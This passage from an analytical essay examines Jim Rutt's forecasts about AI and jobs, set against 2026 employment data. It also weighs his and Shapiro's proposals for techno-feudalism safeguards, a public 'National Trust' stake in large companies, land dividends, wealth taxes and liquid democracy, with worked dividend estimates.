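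Showing that AI caused the fall among young workers is much harder. Fortune (2026) reported that critics blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they accounted for interest rates and remote work, and when they excluded technology firms and computer jobs. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it was larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

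In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at national survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu counted as unemployed people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll figures, because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop is missing from the payroll count of young programmers but counts as employed in the survey.

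Evidence from other countries is similar. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment.

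AI's effect on pay is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were changing the number of workers rather than base pay. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found that wages grew more slowly in American occupations exposed to AI, with no significant difference in employment growth. However, wages in those occupations were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI could have been responsible.

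Rutt's 2024 doubts about total employment have held up better than the idea of rapid replacement. His 2025 timetable ends in 2028 at the earliest, so data through June 2026 can't refute it. But employment in exposed occupations as a group was still growing, and it would have to start falling steeply for employers to replace most office workers by 2030.

Employment looks worse in the technology industry than in the economy as a whole. *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported that the US information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, compared with an average of 8,000 a month over the previous year. That sector includes publishing, film and telecommunications, and many programmers work outside it, for banks or manufacturers, so the figure can't show whether Rutt's pessimistic or optimistic forecast for programmers is coming true.

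Meanwhile, enrolment in US computer science programmes has fallen. Students may be reacting to forecasts like Rutt's as much as to vacancies, so the drop is not independent evidence that the jobs have gone. But it will reduce the supply of new programmers around 2030. If demand for software grows as much as his essay predicts, the shortage of experienced designers he worried about will be worse.

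## Who would gain, and the policies Rutt discusses

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2024, Rutt predicted that AI would make incomes more unequal. He expected people who could create or use AI tools to pull further ahead, while those who couldn't might lose their jobs. He thought the gap would widen most between educated people who work with words and people who work with their hands. He said the economy had been treating manual workers badly since about 1975 and that AI would probably continue the trend.

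A year later, his timetable for automation implied the opposite, since it had machines taking over office work years before physical work. On that timetable, an electrician would keep her earning power longer than a copywriter. Both views could be right at different times. A model makes a good writer more valuable as long as it needs the writer's direction, but once it doesn't, the employer can do without the writer. Rutt did not explain the change. So far the payroll data fit neither view well, because the clearest losses are among young workers in exposed occupations, while their experienced colleagues have kept their jobs.

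By 2025, Rutt was less concerned with which workers would do better than with the gap between workers and owners.

### Why he expected techno-feudalism

Shapiro supplied much of the argument about bargaining power. Workers can demand better pay and political rights because employers lose money when work stops. After the plague killed much of Europe's population, for example, the survivors could ask for more because labour was scarce. Shapiro argued that AI and robots would end labour scarcity for good, and that property and voting rights would weaken once people lost the power to strike.

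Rutt also included finance among those who would gain. In 2022, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Remzi Bajrami on Flow Currency*, he said that finance had lost its last restraint when the United States left the gold standard in 1971, and that by 2006 finance, insurance and real estate accounted for 40% of American corporate profits. He told Shapiro that very big business and very big finance would take all the power if labour had none. Democracy should in theory restrain them, but he thought money had already captured government, regulation and the media. He called the result techno-feudalism, and imagined a country with two princes and perhaps 10,000 knights.

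Rutt said he had first described this outcome, which he called neo-feudalism, in his "Fifth Attractor" essay. He remembered writing it in 2015, but according to the version on Medium, *In Search of the 5th Attractor* (2017), it began as a talk in October 2014. He feared this future long before ChatGPT, and AI gave him a new reason to expect it.

The finance part of the argument is weaker than the labour part. A rise in finance's share of profits after 1971 does not show that leaving the gold standard caused it, because governments also changed banking rules and opened their economies to foreign capital. But there is a good counterexample to the labour part. Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every rich country pays large sums to people whose labour employers do not value highly, especially the elderly. They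 also take the opposite worry seriously, because democracy and the welfare state grew up when industry needed educated urban workers who could organise and strike. Pensions show that people can keep political power after they stop working, but not that a whole population could do so if hardly anyone worked.

### Too much for founders, and too little time

Rutt told Shapiro that he himself had made too much money relative to his contribution, and credited luck and the people he had recruited as well as hard work. He thought that Mark Zuckerberg would happily have built Facebook for ten million dollars.

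In economics, a rent is a payment beyond what it takes to get someone to do the work, so taxing it should not stop the work. But Rutt was judging the prize after Zuckerberg had won it. If one founder in 200 succeeds, a $10 million prize is worth an average of $50,000 to someone deciding whether to start, and many programmers could earn that in a few months. The prize may have to be larger than Rutt suggested, though it is hard to see why it would need to be tens of billions.

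He also thought there was little time to fix these problems. In 2024 he guessed that Game A might have up to 60 years before it ran into one of its fatal traps, and that AI might cut this to 30. In 2023 he told Landry on The Jim Rutt Show that speeding up Game A would be dangerous even if nobody misused AI or built a superintelligence.

Rutt told Bajrami, who writes about alternative economic systems, that the strongest force in Game A was the search for a return on money within about three years. He reasoned that cheaper software lets more projects earn that return, so companies do more of everything, including things that harm other people. Rutt credited Game A with lifting much of humanity out of dire poverty, but said it had no way to slow down or stop.

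The halving is only a guess. It assumes that everything moves twice as fast and that none of the extra speed helps people avoid the traps. AI that speeds up the design of a dangerous virus might also speed up the design of a vaccine, and the time left depends on which moves faster.

### Income without wages

Shapiro's plan for a world without wages is a pyramid with five layers of income. The table lists the examples he gave on The Jim Rutt Show and what Rutt added.

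| Layer | Shapiro's examples | Rutt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Universal benefits | Basic income, free services, savings bonds for babies | Asked who would pay for them |
| Public assets | City and national wealth funds, land and carbon taxes | Public stakes in large companies, a dividend from land |
| Shared private assets | Cooperatives, trusts, part-ownership of a robotaxi | New businesses set up as hybrid cooperatives |
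| Ordinary private assets | Shares, bonds, rental property | Asked how to get them out of a few people's hands |
| Remaining wages | Jobs where customers prefer a person | None |

Shapiro thought a basic income was necessary but not enough, because a government could end it and leave people with nothing. He also wanted towns, states and the national government to build up investments, so that everyone would own part of a growing economy without buying in.

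Rutt asked where the money for universal benefits would come from if nobody had a job. Shapiro suggested taxing land, automation and wealth. He also suggested printing some money, since mass job losses would push prices down. Rutt replied that much of the money would probably have to come from taxes on capital, because there would be no wages to tax and he knew from experience that business owners can easily make their income look smaller.

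He then went further and suggested that the public might take partial ownership of any company with more than $10 million a year in revenue. A "National Trust" might own 60% of a company once its revenue reached $1 billion, and the public share of the very largest companies might later rise to 90% or even 99%. Private managers would still run the companies, because he thought governments were bad at managing businesses.

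Rutt also suggested giving the proceeds of a land tax to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil royalties. He said Hong Kong had been able to keep its tax rate at 15% because revenue from land funded much of the government. Land has a big advantage over companies as a source of revenue, because its owner can't move it to another country. But people pay high prices for land partly because they earn high wages nearby, so if wages fell, a land dividend might shrink just when people needed it.

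Rutt also liked cooperatives. Colorado had made it easier for them to raise money from outside investors, and he thought hybrid cooperatives could help during the transition, although they would still find it harder to attract investment than ordinary companies. Worker-owned cooperatives have a further problem in a world without wages, because a company that needs only five workers would make only those five people rich. Customer-owned cooperatives would spread the money much further.

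### What a 60% stake would pay

Rutt did not say how much each person would receive from the National Trust. The yearly dividend per adult would be

D = (s × P × d) ÷ N

where s is the public share, P is the companies' total yearly profit after tax, d is the fraction of profit they pay out, and N is the number of adults.

For an order-of-magnitude estimate, suppose that American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue earn $2.5 trillion a year after tax, and that there are 270 million American adults. A 60% stake would earn $1.5 trillion, or about $5,600 per adult. If the companies paid out half their profits and invested the rest, each adult would get about $2,800 a year, or $230 a month. A 90% stake would raise that to about $350 a month. In today's economy, the plan would usefully supplement wages but fall far short of replacing them.

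Rutt had a different economy in mind, in which companies no longer paid wages and so might earn much more. If wages and benefits came to $15 trillion a year and half of that became profit at the large companies, their profits would rise to $10 trillion. A 60% stake would then earn about $22,000 per adult, or $11,000 if the companies paid out half their profits.

Even that may be too high. Households would have lost $15 trillion in pay and received $3 trillion to $6 trillion in dividends, so they would buy less and profits would fall. Competition might also force companies to cut prices instead of keeping the savings. That would make the dividend smaller, but each dollar of it would buy more.

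The result also depends on how the public gets the shares. If the large companies were worth 24 times their yearly profits, a 60% stake would cost $36 trillion. Borrowing that much at 4% would cost $1.44 trillion a year in interest, nearly all of the $1.5 trillion the stake would earn. The plan would therefore make the public much money only if it got the shares for far less than they are worth.

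Rutt spoke of "capital appropriation", so he probably did not intend to pay full price. The government could make each company issue three new shares to the Trust for every two that already exist. But existing shareholders, many of them pension funds and ordinary savers, would lose 60% of their holdings. American courts might also order the government to compensate them.

A wealth tax could raise a similar amount without taking over any company. Shapiro suggested a range of rates up to 1%. If Americans owned $170 trillion in total, a 1% tax would raise about $6,300 per adult if no one avoided it. The tax would also apply to homes unless the law exempted them, and the government would have to value everyone's property every year.

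### Investment and companies that leave

Rutt thought that owning a small share of a huge company would still give people enough reason to build it. He guessed that 1% of the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $10 billion. Nvidia had recently passed $4 trillion in market value, so 1% was actually worth over $40 billion, which strengthens his argument. The argument works well for managers and founders.

It works less well for investors, who care about the return on each dollar. If they put up all the money for a new factory and the public takes 60% of the profit, the factory has to earn 20% a year to give them 8%. Many worthwhile projects earn less than that. The Trust could solve this by paying 60% of the cost of new investments, but it would then have less to pay out to citizens.

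The $1 billion threshold would also cause problems. Suppose that a company earns 10% of its revenue as profit and, for simplicity, that the public owns nothing below the threshold. The private owners would keep nearly $100 million a year if revenue were just under $1 billion, but only $40 million if it were just over. They would need $2.5 billion in revenue to keep as much as before. Many owners would split the company in two rather than cross the threshold. A public stake that rose gradually with company size would largely avoid this, and Rutt did talk about a gradual move towards public ownership.

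Companies might also leave. When Shapiro mentioned a proposal to make large companies give shares to their employees, Rutt called it a great start but said it had to be nationwide, because a company could easily move from New York to California. The same reasoning applies to countries. Trammell and Ho explain that public stakes have an advantage over taxes here, because a fund that owns shares receives its dividends wherever the company goes. But this protects only the shares the fund already has, and a founder who expects to lose 60% of a successful company can start it abroad.

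Keeping the government out of management would leave a few private owners with the power that Rutt was worried about, even though the public would get most of the money. If the Trust owned 60% of a company and never voted, anyone with just over 20% of the shares could control it. With a 99% public stake, just over half a percent would be enough. Not voting would also give up what Trammell and Ho see as one of the main advantages of a public fund over a basic income, which is that shareholder votes give citizens some control, through the state, over the companies that support them. But if the Trust did vote, whoever controlled the government could choose the boards of nearly every large company.

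Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid putting all those votes in one place. Trammell and Ho call this universal basic capital and note that the state might restrict people's right to sell the shares. One reason they give for handing out capital instead of cash is that people might save too little of a basic income or invest their savings poorly. But a large public fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

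By 2026, proposals to share ownership had spread well beyond Rutt's circle. In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Saunders contrasts Elon Musk's "universal high income", which the government would pay in cash, with Sam Altman's preference for giving people an ownership share. Altman had earlier funded a study that sent people $1,000 a month. Such a study can show how people use the money, but not how a country without wages would raise it. OpenAI, which Altman runs, has proposed a national fund that AI companies would help start. In May 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to explore universal basic capital, according to ZNetwork's *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*.

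These proposals face less resistance than Rutt's would, partly because they leave open how much owners would have to give up. Other proposals try to avoid taking anything from owners. In *A Trust Fund for Everyone*, Varoufakis (2025) proposes paying a basic dividend through a public digital money platform, without new taxes or debt. That might get money to people, but it would leave company ownership unchanged, and ownership is the source of the power Rutt feared.

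Capita's *The New Commons* and Rutt also differ on why the public deserves a share. The paper argues that wealth from machines that improve themselves can't justly belong to any one person or company. Rutt's argument about luck doesn't depend on how capable the machines are, and it would have justified taking more from founders like him before AI existed.

### Who could make it happen

Rutt and Shapiro agreed that people would need political power before they could get a share of the wealth. Rutt's most radical suggestion was to make all financial records public. Anyone could look up any transaction and trace it to a human being through at most five companies or other legal entities. When he first proposed this in 2012, many people were horrified, so he added an allowance of $2,000 a month in anonymous money for vices.

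Rutt argued that companies and governments could already find out almost anything about ordinary people, who could find out very little about them. Shapiro objected that complete openness could create a surveillance state. If a government banned gay marriage again, for example, the records could expose people to punishment. Rutt agreed that this was a danger and said he would not open the records without a sound democracy in place. A narrower version would publish the owners of large companies but not private purchases. That would help the National Trust catch owners who split up their companies, and would avoid most of Shapiro's objection.

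Rutt favoured a democracy in which people can vote on every issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. His *Liquid Democracy* divides legislation into about 25 areas, so a voter could give her defence vote to a cousin in the Air Force and her environment vote to the Sierra Club, and take either back at any time. He wanted built-in delays to stop people from voting away their rights in a panic. He also proposed paying delegates $5 a month per voter, or about $12.7 billion a year in total, because unpaid delegates would burn out or take money from lobbyists.

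Rutt told Shapiro that the German Greens' trial of liquid democracy was a disaster. He almost certainly meant the Pirate Party, which he names correctly in the essay. It entered four state parliaments in 2011 and 2012, then lost all its seats in Berlin in 2016. Rutt blames amateur candidates, infighting and too much openness, and concludes that the tool itself worked. But how much to make public is part of the tool's design, and he admits that the party's choice caused a privacy backlash that nearly broke the experiment. That backlash counts against his own public ledger, and he writes in the essay that there is "no clean answer" to balancing privacy and accountability.

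A smaller trial in Sweden lasted longer. In 12 years on a town council near Stockholm, a party called Demoex developed about 80 proposals and brought 33 to the council, which passed six with changes. That is respectable for a tiny party, but the other parties still ran the council, so the trial does not show that liquid democracy can govern even a town.

Rutt wanted to begin with ten towns, then move to a hundred, then to counties, states, nations and finally the world. At five years per stage, this would take 30 years, which is all the time he thought Game A might have left. In the essay he suggests a quicker start, with candidates for existing offices promising to vote as their constituents instruct. Several Americans tried this between 2017 and 2019, without much success.

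He told Shapiro that none of this would happen without organised pressure from ordinary people, and that techno-feudalism was the obvious alternative. He also warned that extreme concentration of wealth could end in violent revolt.

Rutt's example of peaceful pressure came from ancient Rome. The common people several times marched out of the city and threatened to start another one, and the ruling families gave them more political rights to bring them back. As Rutt told the story, the threat worked because the rich did not want to empty their own chamber pots. Rulers with robots to do that work could let everyone else leave, so if people are going to use their labour to win a share of the machines, they have to do it while employers still need them.
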